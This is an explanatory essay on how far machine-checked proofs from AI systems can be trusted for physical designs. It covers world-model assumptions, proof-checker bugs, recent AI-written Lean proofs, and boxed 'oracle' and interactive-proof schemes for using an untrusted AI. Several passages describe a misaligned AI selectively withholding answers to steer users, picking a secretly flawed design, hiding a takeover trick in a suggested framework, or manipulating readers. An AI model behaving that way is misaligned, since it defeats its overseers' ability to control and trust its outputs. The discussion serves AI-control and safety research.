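# What formally verified AI outputs can establish about the feasibility of real-world designs

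## What a machine-checked proof about a design says

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a design has a stated property. Engineers apply it to chips, and Mehta notes in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that in France, researchers have found errors this way in a program for working out family benefits. Experts long had to write the proofs by hand, which was expensive. AI systems can now write them too, so a person can use an AI system's design without trusting the system. The system returns the design with a proof, the person checks the proof with a simple program, and if it passes, she relies on the design.

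People disagree about how far a machine-checked proof about a design can be relied on. The proof settles a mathematical question, but the design has to work when built from real materials. The disagreement is sharpest where nobody could undo a mistake. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on catastrophic risk from AI, uses *pivotal act* to mean a deliberate action large enough to stop anyone from building an AI that destroys the world. Whoever carried one out would probably get only one attempt, so they would need very good grounds for believing beforehand that the plan would work.

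### If the model holds, the design meets the specification

A *formal proof* is a derivation written so that a program, called a *proof checker*, can check every step against fixed rules. The checker accepts or rejects the derivation regardless of who or what wrote it. Before anything can be proved about a design, someone must write a *specification*, which states precisely what the design must do or must never do, and a *world model*, which formally describes the surroundings and physical behaviour that the proof assumes. A *verified output* is an AI system's answer whose stated property a proof checker has confirmed.

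Every verified output about a physical design has the same conditional form. If the world model M holds, then design d meets specification S:

$$M \Rightarrow S(d)$$

The checker confirms the whole conditional. It does not confirm M.

A battery charger makes a good example, because the arithmetic fits in a few lines. The specification is that the charger must never get hotter than 50 °C. The world model consists of three bounds and a law of cooling. The charger gives off at most 110 W of heat. Its cooling carries away at least 8 W for every degree by which the charger is warmer than the air. The air is at most 35 °C. Write P for the heat given off, h for the cooling per degree, A for the air temperature and T for the temperature of the charger. The temperature is steady when heat leaves as fast as it arrives, so that P = h(T − A), and therefore

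$$T = A + \frac{P}{h} \le 35 + \frac{110}{8} = 48.75\ {}^\circ\mathrm{C}.$$

That is 1.25 degrees under the limit. The argument also covers the time before the temperature settles. At 48.75 °C the charger is at least 13.75 degrees warmer than the air, so it sheds at least 8 × 13.75 = 110 W, which is the most it can produce. A charger that starts cooler than 48.75 °C therefore can't get hotter than that. A proof checker would accept all of this.

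If dust settles on the cooling fins until they carry away only 6 W per degree, the worst-case temperature rises to 35 + 110/6, or about 53.3 °C, which is above the charger's limit. The proof is still valid and the theorem is still true, but the theorem no longer applies to this charger because one of its assumptions no longer holds.

A design can still stay within its limit when an assumption fails. The same dusty charger in a room at 25 °C settles at about 43.3 °C. Even in the hottest permitted air, the charger stays within 50 °C as long as the cooling carries away at least 110/15, or about 7.33 W per degree. The owner of the dusty charger no longer has the guarantee. Her charger may still stay within 50 °C, but she would have to measure something to find out.

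The proof also treats the charger as having one temperature throughout, so it does not rule out a hot spot inside the case. The design is feasible only if a factory can make fins that shed 8 W per degree at a price people would pay, which the proof does not establish.

### What the checker takes over, and what people must still trust

A proof checker goes through a derivation line by line, confirming that each line follows from earlier ones by a rule of inference. For example, if a derivation has reached both A and "A implies B", a rule permits the line B. The checker rejects the derivation if any line fails this test, and the author's reasons for choosing a line play no part in the check. Checking a proof is mostly routine, even though finding one can take an enormous search. Similarly, it is easy to confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051 but tedious to find those factors.

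The character of the author therefore drops out. A confused or dishonest author who submits a valid derivation has still submitted a valid derivation.

The most extreme case so far dates from 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. He had worked with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, the programming language and proof checker that most mathematicians in this area use. Alpöge did not claim to understand all of it. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, he conceded that his own summary of the parts Claude had worked out "might make zero sense". A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026),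 declared full confidence that the proof was correct. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems.)

Their confidence depended on conditions that they made some effort to meet. For a design, people must still trust the checker, the axioms, the specification and the world model. The Riemann case is informative about the first three, but not about the world model.

*The checker* is software and can have bugs. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in September 2026, describes a flaw in Lean, since patched, that let a tiny bogus proof of the theorem pass. One defence is to keep the trusted part small. In Lean, this part is a short piece of code called the kernel. Another defence is to write versions of the kernel in different programming languages, because a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another (Hindustan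 Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*). The Lean and Mathlib communities ran the Riemann proof through Lean's kernel and several independent checkers. Formal proofs also show that two of these checkers never accept a false proof, assuming that set theory itself is sound. The checks ran on an inert export of the proof so that malicious code hidden in the source files could not interfere.

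Axioms are statements that a proof may use without proving them. An author who can add axioms freely can prove anything, so a careful user checks which ones a proof uses. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, found that the main theorems of the Riemann proof depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. In a proof about a charger, "the cooling carries away at least 8 W per degree" is a similar assumption, which the proof uses but does not establish.

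A person has to read the specification, because Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement in the file, and that statement might be weaker than what everyone had in mind. For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib communities had an advantage that a designer of chargers will usually lack. Experts had put a formal statement of the hypothesis into Mathlib and vetted it well before the proof appeared. Two independent programs then confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

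The check also doesn't cover any explanation in ordinary language that comes with the proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a short argument that the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The argument wrongly factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to turn this argument into Lean, the chatbot corrected the factors without saying so and returned a valid proof of the theorem, even though the original argument was false. An explanation of why a verified design works may likewise be wrong even if the proof that comes with it is valid.

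*The world model* has no counterpart in the Riemann case. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which is a mathematical object, so a proof settles it once the checker, the axioms and the statement are in order. A charger can still overheat when all three are in order, because the world model may omit something that affects the physical device, such as dust.

### How well AI systems now write formal proofs

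As recently as November 2025, the landmark was AlphaProof, the main system behind Google DeepMind's silver-medal performance on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. *Nature* published the paper on AlphaProof that month, according to the milestones kept by Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean.

A year later it looks like a low bar. Logical Intelligence (2026), a company that sells verification tools, reported in May that its agent Aleph had solved 668 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of university-level competition problems stated formally. It said the best systems had solved under 2% the summer before. It also claimed 94% on VeriSoftBench, a test of proofs about real software, which is closer to verifying designs. These are the vendor's own figures and should be treated with caution, though later developments make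 them easy to believe.

Some of the work that followed translated mathematics that people had already worked out. In September, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, dozens of Claude agents took eleven days to write a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who had led a community effort to write one since 2024, compiled the code himself. In November the start-up Axiom Math announced that its agents had translated the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry, into Lean. Mehta puts the original at about 7,654 pages and the Lean version at about 16 million lines.

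AI systems were proving new theorems in the same months. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, with most of the content generated by an unreleased model. About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), and OpenAI acknowledged that some of the rest might contain errors. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. Proof checkers are good at catching this kind of error. Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to prove correct or fixable, but he worries about the majority that have no Lean proof.

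The Riemann proof came six weeks after that. On this evidence, writing formal proofs is ceasing to be the bottleneck, at least where mathematicians have already agreed on the definitions. But Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that this skill generalizes poorly beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. Even an AI system that could prove anything provable would need a specification and a world model to prove things about.

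### A theorem about fluid equations and a glass of water

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them for aircraft and blood flow. For a fluid of constant density they are

$$\partial_t u + (u\cdot\nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu\,\Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0,$$

where u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity (the internal friction that smooths motion out) and f any force applied from outside. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without bound in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for an answer to any of four precise versions of the question, labelled A to D.

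In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI announced on 8 September that an internal system had proved versions C and D, which allow an outside force. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) states the theorem exactly. For every positive viscosity, there exist a smooth force, confined to a bounded region and time interval, and a smooth flow that starts from rest, whose energy stays finite and whose speed grows without bound as time approaches 1. The theorem does not settle versions A and B, which have no outside force.

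The Lean proof passes the checker, and Quanta Magazine reported that this gives mathematicians confidence in the result. However, Bastounis and colleagues found that the Lean code does not follow the written paper. For example, one estimate in the paper needs control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five. They did not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen, one of the three, thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. So there are good reasons to accept the theorem, but fewer to accept the published explanation of it. On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University made a stronger claim, for a fluid with no outside force. Nobody outside their team had checked it when Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* appeared.

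Even if the theorem is true, it does not follow that water can move infinitely fast. OpenAI says in its own announcement that a real fluid cannot, and that the result therefore marks a breakdown in how the equations model the fluid. The equations treat water as continuous, but water is made of molecules. The flow in the proof is a vortex whose core shrinks as it speeds up, and once the core is only a few molecules wide, "the velocity at a point" has no meaning. The assumption of constant density fails sooner, since water compresses noticeably as its speed nears the speed of sound in water, about 1.5 km per second. The fluid in the theorem also fills all of space, with no walls. The proof shows that a suitable force exists, but it does not describe a pump or paddle that could apply it.

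This theorem's conclusion itself shows that the model fails, because a model that predicts infinite speed must have stopped describing water at some earlier moment. Most models fail without any such sign. The charger's equation gives a sensible 48.75 °C whether or not the fins are clean, so somebody had to notice the dust to know that the model no longer applied.

The equations remain just as useful to aircraft designers, who trust them because of measurements rather than a proof. The same is true of Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind three of the four fundamental forces. OpenAI announced on 26 October that a model had proved the theory mathematically sound, and a committee of five physicists said on 10 November that it was satisfied, after checking that the Lean statement matched the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes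 the physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, as calling the proof a "very important milestone". He thought it unlikely to change how physicists work, since they already had decades of predictions that matched experiment.

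## The view that fully checked answers are safe but of little use

Mathematicians could accept the Riemann proof without trusting the AI system that helped write it. Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* describes a stricter arrangement in which nobody sees the proof. It is an unfinished dialogue for Arbital, an explanatory website, written long before AI systems could write difficult proofs. The critic in the dialogue concludes that the arrangement might be safe but would be useless.

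In writing on AI safety, an *oracle* is usually a superintelligent AI that only answers questions. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) notes that the word also covers ordinary systems that people query for one kind of task. The dialogue begins with an AI that answers any question and ends with something close to a theorem prover.

### From an AI that acts to an AI that returns one bit

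Alice proposes an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Bob objects, comparing it with a "Genie", an AI that acts in the world. A Genie that could build its own nanotechnology might stop other AIs from becoming superintelligent, at least for a while, and Bob finds it much harder to see how answers alone would do that. He would not give up that ability for an oracle that was only 0.01% safer than the Genie, or 99.9% as difficult to build. People could ask the oracle to write the code for a Genie, but then the oracle would be no easier to build safely than the Genie.

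Alice replies by taking things away from the AI. She puts it in a sealed chamber on the Moon with one radio link, then inside three layers of simulation, and tells it nothing about its hardware. Bob answers that it could still manipulate the people who read its answers. Alice won't tell it about people. Bob says that it could deduce a great deal from its own code. (*Thinking Inside the Box*, a paper in the journal *Minds and Machines*, likewise finds that an AI confined to answering questions still presents considerable challenges.)

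So Alice limits the answer to a few bits. Bob points out that the AI could send extra information by choosing when to answer, so she fixes the time. He asks what anyone could do with so little information, and she suggests asking which of two policies is better for getting the world out of its trouble with AI. Bob thinks even one bit is too many for this question, because an AI with the wrong goals could name the policy that favours a hostile AI in the future, and nobody could check the answer.

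In Alice's last version, people choose a theorem in advance. The AI tries to prove it in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), a standard set of axioms for nearly all ordinary mathematics. The proof goes to a checker, which outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 otherwise. Thermite then destroys the checker. Bob agrees that this "might actually work".

Of the two one-bit designs, the one that compares policies lets the AI give either answer, while the one that proves theorems outputs a 1 only if the AI finds a valid proof. *Relevant limited AI*, a companion page, adds that the AI should not know the checker's code and that the checker should discard the proof. With these precautions, a 1 is trustworthy if nobody can hack the checker. That condition may not hold, since a flaw in Lean let a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem pass.

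The user learns much less from a 0. The theorem may have no proof, or the AI may have failed to find one or withheld one it found. If people ask about twenty theorems, all of which the AI can prove, it can choose any of 2²⁰ (about a million) patterns of answers. It can't make a false theorem look proved, assuming that ZF is sound, but it can steer anyone who draws conclusions from a 0.

Yudkowsky argues that people overestimate how much safety they gain by restricting an AI, and that an AI restricted enough to be safe often has no obvious use. He recommends saying exactly how the restricted AI is supposed to save the world, because the details tend to reveal that the plan is either unsafe or not very useful.

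### Thinking up the theorem

Alice first suggests asking the box whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable. Bob replies that the answer doesn't affect the mathematics done at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works on the theory of AI. Most of the work there is thinking up theorems, he says, and the researchers almost never know exactly which theorem they want without also knowing whether it follows from the axioms. The exceptions have lasted "maybe 7 days at a time". He thinks that if they had owned the box all along, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, while theirs would be a week or a month ahead.

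*A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle*, a post on the forum LessWrong, provides some evidence for this view, though its author was arguing the other way. The post lists twenty uses for a proof oracle, including unbreakable encryption, better AI chips, a stock-trading algorithm and a chatbot that is provably "helpful, harmless and honest". It assumes the oracle can also turn an informal question into a formal one. Commenters objected that this translation was most of the work. One wrote that to profit from the stock market, you would first need to find the right theorem to prove, and that this would be the hard part. The same commenter said that many people had spent years trying to formally state the "diamond alignment problem", roughly how to get an AI to make diamonds, and had not finished. The author conceded that only two or three of the twenty uses were practical with systems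 built before the singularity.

One item on the list, the Collatz conjecture, needs no such work because it is already a precise statement, whereas nobody has stated what "honest" means with comparable precision. According to the conjecture, if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1.

Bob's estimate of a week or a month is probably too low. It includes only the time researchers spent stuck on a known statement when they worked without the box. With the box, they could write down a rough definition, ask whether it has the consequences they want, and drop it the same afternoon if it doesn't. But they would still have to write each definition themselves, so his main point still holds for the theory of AI.

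### Engineers often know what to ask

A comment on the Arbital page, probably by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, says that the box is equivalent to a good SAT solver, up to a constant factor. SAT is short for satisfiability. A SAT problem is a formula built from variables that are each true or false, such as

$$(x \lor y) \land (\lnot x \lor z) \land (\lnot y \lor \lnot z).$$

A logical formula might require that x or y is true, that x is false or z is true, and that y and z are not both true. Making x and z true and y false satisfies it. A SAT solver either finds a satisfying assignment or determines that none exists. This can be very hard because n variables have 2ⁿ possible assignments. With 300 variables there are about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

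A question about proofs can be turned into SAT by limiting the length of the proof. One variable represents each bit of a candidate proof, and further variables and clauses describe each step of the proof checker's work. The formula has a satisfying assignment exactly when some proof within the limit passes the checker. A SAT problem can also be turned into a question about proofs, since a satisfying assignment is itself a short proof that the formula is satisfiable. Each device can therefore be used in place of the other, though "up to a constant factor" slightly overstates the equivalence because the usual translations grow somewhat faster than the proof.

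The comparison fails without the limit on proof length. *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn't know*, another LessWrong post, explains that an oracle for provability with no such limit would also decide whether any given program ever stops. If a program stops, a record of its run proves that it does. If it never stops, axioms that prove only true statements about arithmetic can't prove that it stops. Asking the oracle whether "this program stops" is provable would therefore reveal whether the program stops, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this in every case. A SAT solver has to search only a finite space, and so does any version of Alice's box that somebody could build.

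The word "good" matters in this comparison because no ordinary solver could blindly search for a proof as long as the Riemann proof, which ran to 17 million lines. Even at twenty characters a line, a SAT formula for a proof of that length would need more than two billion variables for the text alone.

Still, the comparison makes it easier to judge the claim that people don't know what to ask, because engineers have been asking SAT solvers questions for decades. Suppose a company designs a new circuit for adding two 64-bit numbers and wants to know whether it ever disagrees with an older circuit that the company trusts. There are 2¹²⁸ pairs of inputs, too many to test, but an engineer can translate the question into a formula. Any assignment that satisfies the formula gives inputs that trigger a bug, and if no assignment does, the circuits always agree. Fleury (2024), in *SAT solvers*, notes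 that many verification methods rely on such solvers for all or part of a problem, and finds that the solvers have improved steadily since the early 1990s.

Mathematicians sometimes have questions of this kind too. A blog post from the French research institute Inria describes how Boris Konev and Alexei Lisitsa reduced a case of an old conjecture by Paul Erdős to a large SAT formula. A solver reported in about two hours that the formula had no solution, which was the result they needed to prove that case.

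Bob's complaint therefore describes MIRI's research much better than it describes circuit design. The physical charger from the previous section falls between the two. Its specification is easy to write (never exceed 50 °C), but the theorem also needs a world model, and someone has to think of dust before asking about it. An engineer without a design can ask whether one exists and, as noted in a later comment on the Arbital page, could then recover it through a series of yes-or-no questions.

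The engineering uses give people reasons to relax Alice's safety measures. A company checking circuits has thousands of questions and wants to see the bugs, but her box gives one bit and then destroys its checker. If the company relaxes both rules, the AI has many more opportunities to influence people through what it answers and what it withholds.

### Adding to a common pool

When Alice says that the box could speed up mathematics in general, Bob calls this "contributing one more thingy to a big pool". She protests that it could take mathematics further than people would in two hundred years. But Bob is asking whether the box would stop anyone from building a catastrophic AI, which is a much higher standard than ordinary usefulness. *Relevant limited AI* reports that nobody has stated a plan that could save the world using only a superhuman ability to tell which theorems are provable. Declaring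 that everyone should build only provability oracles wouldn't help either, because humanity can't coordinate well enough to keep to one kind of AI indefinitely.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alice gave as an example now exists. It is an extraordinary result, but as Bob predicted, it has no obvious bearing on which AI systems people build next.

However, the pool is a poor description of a very strong solver, because one group could keep the solver to itself, whereas everyone can use a published theorem. In *What would you do with a solution to 3-SAT?*, LessWrong users discussed uses for a fast method of solving every 3-SAT problem. (3-SAT is a restricted form of SAT that is just as hard in general, and many experts doubt that such a method exists.) They could use it to plan routes, draw exact inferences from probabilistic models, and find the smallest circuit that reproduces some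 data. Given the first hundred Fibonacci numbers, that would be a circuit for the rule that generates them. They could also break most encryption, which would work best while nobody else knew. One participant would have used this advantage to make a fortune on the stock market and spent it on making AI go well. A superhuman prover need not be this strong, since some codes may defeat any intelligence, but even a partial advantage could matter. The later discussion of pivotal acts covers whether it could ever be large enough for Bob's purpose.

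A solver like this might also increase the danger. One participant in the 3-SAT discussion suggested asking it for a small model that reproduces some sensory data, and then for a sequence of actions that, according to the model, would probably bring about a chosen outcome. Together, these steps form a planner. He thought this would make an unfriendly AI comparatively easy to build but would help much less in building a friendly one. Another participant objected that the solver only helps with precisely defined questions. But these questions become precise once someone has chosen the data, the size of the model and the outcome. Alice's precautions protect people from the AI inside the box, but not from a user who asks for something dangerous.

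### Letting the AI suggest the theorem

Alice proposes that the AI help people who don't know what to ask by showing them the form of a "tiling agent", an AI design that would build successors with the same goals as itself. Bob is alarmed that the AI might slip in "some deadly trick of decision theory" that lets it take over. The proof wouldn't expose the trick unless the theorem happened to rule it out. By letting the AI choose what to prove, Alice would again give it many ways to influence how people build future AI systems.

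His objection is about how a design is selected, and a hypothetical example shows why it is strong. Suppose a million designs meet a specification, all with equally valid proofs, and just one has a fatal flaw that the specification doesn't cover. Someone picking at random has a one in a million chance of getting the flawed design, but a hostile AI that knows about the flaw can pick it every time.

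This can happen even if the AI is not hostile. In the 3-SAT discussion, two users considered using a solver to find phrases that a simulated person would classify as insights. One worried that many of the results would be "mindhacks", phrases classified as insights only because they manipulate the reader, and that the risk would grow with the difficulty of the problem. The other proposed keeping the phrases short, printing the top 100,000 in random order and having a team review them. These measures would make it harder for one bad phrase to do damage, but someone would still have to read the phrases.

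How much this matters depends on what the specification leaves open. A suggested lemma in number theory leaves little room for hidden harm once a checker has confirmed it, but a framework for building AI, which is the case Bob has in mind, leaves a great deal of room. Mathematicians in 2026 have released far more than Alice's one-bit limit would allow. Alpöge released the whole Riemann proof, and OpenAI published its manuscripts.

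## The view that checked answers could deliver whole designs

Alice's box outputs a single bit so that the AI can't choose what people read. In *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, a 2022 post on LessWrong, Simon Fischer describes how people might get a whole design from an AI they don't trust, still without giving it that choice, by asking a question that determines every bit of the design in advance. The AI could then only supply that design or fail to answer.

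Fischer was replying to Yudkowsky, who argued that nobody knows how to give a superintelligent AI the right goals, and that people can't carry out a pivotal act with an AI that has the wrong ones. Yudkowsky concluded that somebody will eventually run a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals and it will destroy humanity. Fischer disputes the claim that an AI with the wrong goals can't help with a pivotal act. He doesn't offer a finished plan for one, but he thinks that safe access to checked answers would greatly change what people could attempt.

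### Reading out a design bit by bit

A *certificate* is data that lets a checker confirm an answer quickly, meaning in *polynomial time*. The number of steps then grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as n² or n³. By contrast, a search through all n-bit designs takes twice as long with each extra bit. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every true "yes" has a certificate. SAT is in NP because a satisfying assignment is a certificate. Another question in NP is whether some charger design of at most a million bits has a proof of similar length that it meets its specification. The certificate is the design together with the proof.

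Yes-or-no answers are enough to recover a design. Suppose a design is three bits long and the specification asks for exactly two 1s, so the valid designs are 011, 101 and 110. Does any valid design start with 0? Yes, so the first bit can be 0. Does any start with 00? No, so the second bit is 1. Is 010 valid? No, so the design is 011. Each question settles one more bit, so an n-bit design takes about n questions. A one-megabyte file would take about eight million, which is a lot for a person but not for a program. If people don't know how long the design should be, they can first find the shortest possible length by asking whether any valid design is shorter than some number of bits and narrowing the range.

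Because the procedure always tries 0 before 1, it ends at the valid design that comes first in dictionary order. If every answer is true, the AI can't substitute 110. Each "yes" comes with a certificate, but if people accepted a "no" without proof, the AI could falsely deny that any valid design starts with 0, and they would move on to the designs that start with 1. By choosing which answers to falsify, it could lead them to any of the three valid designs, or, if there were a million, to the one with a fatal flaw. So every "no" needs a proof that no valid design starts with the bits in question.

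Proofs that no solution exists are much harder to obtain than certificates. Nobody knows a general way to write short ones, and most experts doubt that there is one. Couillard, Czerner and colleagues note in *Making IP = PSPACE Practical* (2023) that for difficult SAT problems, a proof that no assignment works can take up petabytes in a common format. A user with an ordinary computer could hardly receive such a proof, let alone check it.

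### Testing a strong prover with random questions

An *interactive proof* avoids the long document. A powerful *prover*, which nobody has to trust, tries to convince a weak *verifier* of a claim by answering a series of questions. The verifier is a program that runs in polynomial time and can toss coins. An honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true claim, but any prover would need luck to convince it of a false one, and repeating the test makes the chance of that arbitrarily small.

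The verifier has to flip coins because otherwise a prover could predict every question and write down all the answers beforehand, and that script would be an ordinary certificate. As Fischer mentions, interactive proofs with a predictable verifier cover only problems in NP.

The three-bit designs show what the coins add. Suppose that the AI wants to keep people away from 011 and claims that no valid design starts with 0. The verifier first turns the specification into algebra, with "and" becoming multiplication and "not x" becoming 1 − x. Call the second and third bits y and z. A design that starts with 0 is valid when y and z are both 1, so the formula is just yz, which equals 1 for a valid design and 0 for any other. The number of valid designs that start with 0 is therefore

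$$\sum_{y\in\{0,1\}}\ \sum_{z\in\{0,1\}} yz = 1.$$

The AI claims that this sum is 0. With two free bits, the verifier could add up the four terms, but with 300 there would be 2³⁰⁰ terms, so it uses a test that doesn't require adding them. The arithmetic is modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101.

1. The verifier asks for the sum over z, with y left as a variable. The true answer is y·0 + y·1 = y. The values of this formula at y = 0 and y = 1 add up to 1, which would expose the AI. It has to send a different formula whose two values add up to 0. Say it sends the constant 0.
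2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 37, and puts it in place of y. The true formula gives 37 and the AI's gives 0. The AI now has to defend the claim that 37z, summed over z = 0 and z = 1, comes to 0.
3. The verifier asks for the formula with z left as a variable. The truth is 37z, whose two values add up to 37, so the AI has to send something false again. Say it sends 0 again.
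4. The verifier picks a random number for z, say 58, and works out yz for itself. It gets 37 × 58 = 2,146, which leaves a remainder of 25. The AI's formula gives 0, so the verifier rejects the claim.

The formulas here are straight lines, and two different lines cross at most once, so a false formula matches the true one at no more than one of the 101 numbers. The AI has two chances to get such a match, so it escapes detection with a probability of at most 2/101, or about 2%.

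If the AI had known that the verifier would pick 37, it could have sent 41 + 19y. At 0 and 1 this formula gives 41 and 60, which add to 101 and so count as 0. At 37 it gives 744, which leaves a remainder of 37 when divided by 101, as the true formula does. From then on the AI could have told the truth and passed.

This method is the sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised. Each extra bit doubles the number of designs but adds only one round to the test. *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldreich, 2017) gives the general bound: a false claim passes with probability at most md/q, where m is the number of variables in the formula, d is the highest power to which any of them is raised, and q is the prime modulus used for the arithmetic. With 300 bits, powers up to 10 and a prime near 2⁶¹, the bound is about one in 10¹⁵.

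According to the chronology in *Lecture Notes 22*, results from 1987 suggested that interactive proofs might be little more powerful than static ones. Then on 13 December 1989 Lund and his co-authors showed that interactive proofs cover counting problems, like the one in the example. Thirteen days later Adi Shamir proved a much stronger theorem, which he published as *IP = PSPACE* (1992). He showed that two classes of questions are the same. *IP* is the class of questions that have interactive proofs. *PSPACE* is the class of questions that a computer can answer, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

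PSPACE easily covers proofs of absence. A program can check whether any valid design starts with 00 by trying every candidate in turn and erasing each one before the next, so it only needs room for one at a time. PSPACE also covers harder questions, such as who wins many board games on boards of any size. Barrington and Maciel (2000) explain in *Lecture 14*, a lecture for undergraduates, that a weak verifier who asks random questions can test a claimed winning strategy in such a game as well as a clever opponent can. They find this surprising because one would expect the test to need a clever opponent.

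Fischer calls his proposed device an IP-oracle. The AI plays the prover, people supply the verifier, and only the verifier's conclusion comes out.

### Why the AI has no choice of design

People could also skip the separate questions and ask for the whole design at once, requiring that it come first in dictionary order among the shortest valid designs. Computer scientists had studied this idea before Fischer wrote his post. In *Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs*, Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden (2017) define interactive proofs that lead the verifier to one particular solution. A dishonest prover can make the verifier reject, but has only a small chance of making it accept a different solution.

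They point out that a prover with the power of PSPACE can do this for any problem in NP, although the number of rounds grows with the size of the problem. They also show that a fixed number of rounds is unlikely to be enough for the hardest problems in NP, because if it were, a widely held conjecture about how complexity classes relate would be false. This probably matters little for a design, since both sides are programs and can exchange many messages.

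Goemans, Goldwasser and Holden (2019), in *Fine Grained Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs*, give a cryptographic example that closely resembles Bob's worry about hidden flaws. Suppose a central authority publishes numbers that everyone will use for encryption. The numbers may pass every test but still be of a rare kind that the authority secretly knows how to break. Requiring the authority to prove that its numbers are the first valid ones in an agreed order prevents it from picking bad ones.

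The first valid design could still be a bad one by accident. If flaws are unrelated to the order, the risk is the same as in a random pick. However, an order that puts short designs first favors designs that leave out parts. The shortest valid design for a charger, for example, will leave out the fuse unless the specification demands one. People could avoid this bias by fixing a length and shuffling the order with coin tosses. Fischer similarly warns that new AI algorithms found with the oracle could still be unsafe for all the usual reasons, even though the oracle wouldn't have picked them out of malice.

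An uncooperative AI could also withhold answers, which Fischer calls a potentially fatal obstacle.

### An objection under the post

One reader doubted that the box would help with a pivotal act. If people wrote the specification of a nanotechnology system into a theorem and the box returned a 1, the reader thought they would learn only that the problem can be solved, when it "could still be extremely hard to solve". The reader thought a box that gave out designs would be a different device, closer to a classic oracle. Fischer replied that the reader was describing a weaker version, which he calls the NP-oracle and which resembles Alice's box. He wrote that people could use the IP-oracle to extract complete answers, including designs, by binary search, in which each question halves the remaining possibilities.

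Fischer is right that a series of proved answers yields the object itself, although, as the reader says, one "yes" proves only that it exists. The reader is also right that a megabyte is far more information than one bit. But if people discard every incomplete run, the AI can bring about only two results, the design or nothing, and Alice's box also has only two possible results.

The reader's objection still applies when the theorem specifies too little. If it covers only an arrangement of atoms, the extracted answer is a list of positions, with no instructions for putting atoms there. Fischer suggests specifying the manufacturing processes along with the devices, but this makes the theorem harder to write.

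### What people would ask for

Fischer rates each use of the IP-oracle by whether it seems possible and whether it would amount to a pivotal act:

| Use | Possible? | Pivotal? |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems, designing software and hardware to a specification, finding software flaws, breaking codes | Pretty clearly | Probably not |
| Designing nanotechnology | Unclear | Clearly |
| Designing more capable AI | Probably | No |
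| Designing AI that people can interpret | Unclear | Maybe |

The two uses that might be pivotal might also be impossible. Software and hardware are promising uses because engineers already have precise languages for describing them. Fischer expects these uses to bring in money and power, though he worries that news of the oracle would also draw more investment into AI. He reasons that it might be possible to specify a nanotechnology device mathematically, since physics and chemistry follow mathematical laws. He says he isn't qualified to judge how hard this would be, or how much of the design work the AI would then do.

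Fischer's two AI entries use the same search for different purposes. People could look for components that make an AI more capable, while keeping control of every change, or for components they can understand. Developers now train neural networks by adjusting millions of continuous numbers, and the results are hard to interpret. An oracle could search other kinds of program, including ones required to be simple or modular. Fischer hopes this might lead to a limited AI that is safe enough to carry out a pivotal act. The approach would require someone to define a space of interpretable programs, and he offers no definition.

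*A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* also relies on extraction, and notes that such an oracle can answer requests of the form "find X such that X has property Y". One of its more practical ideas is to take a formal language for describing chips and request the AI chip that best achieves a stated goal. This request would fit in the first row of Fischer's table.

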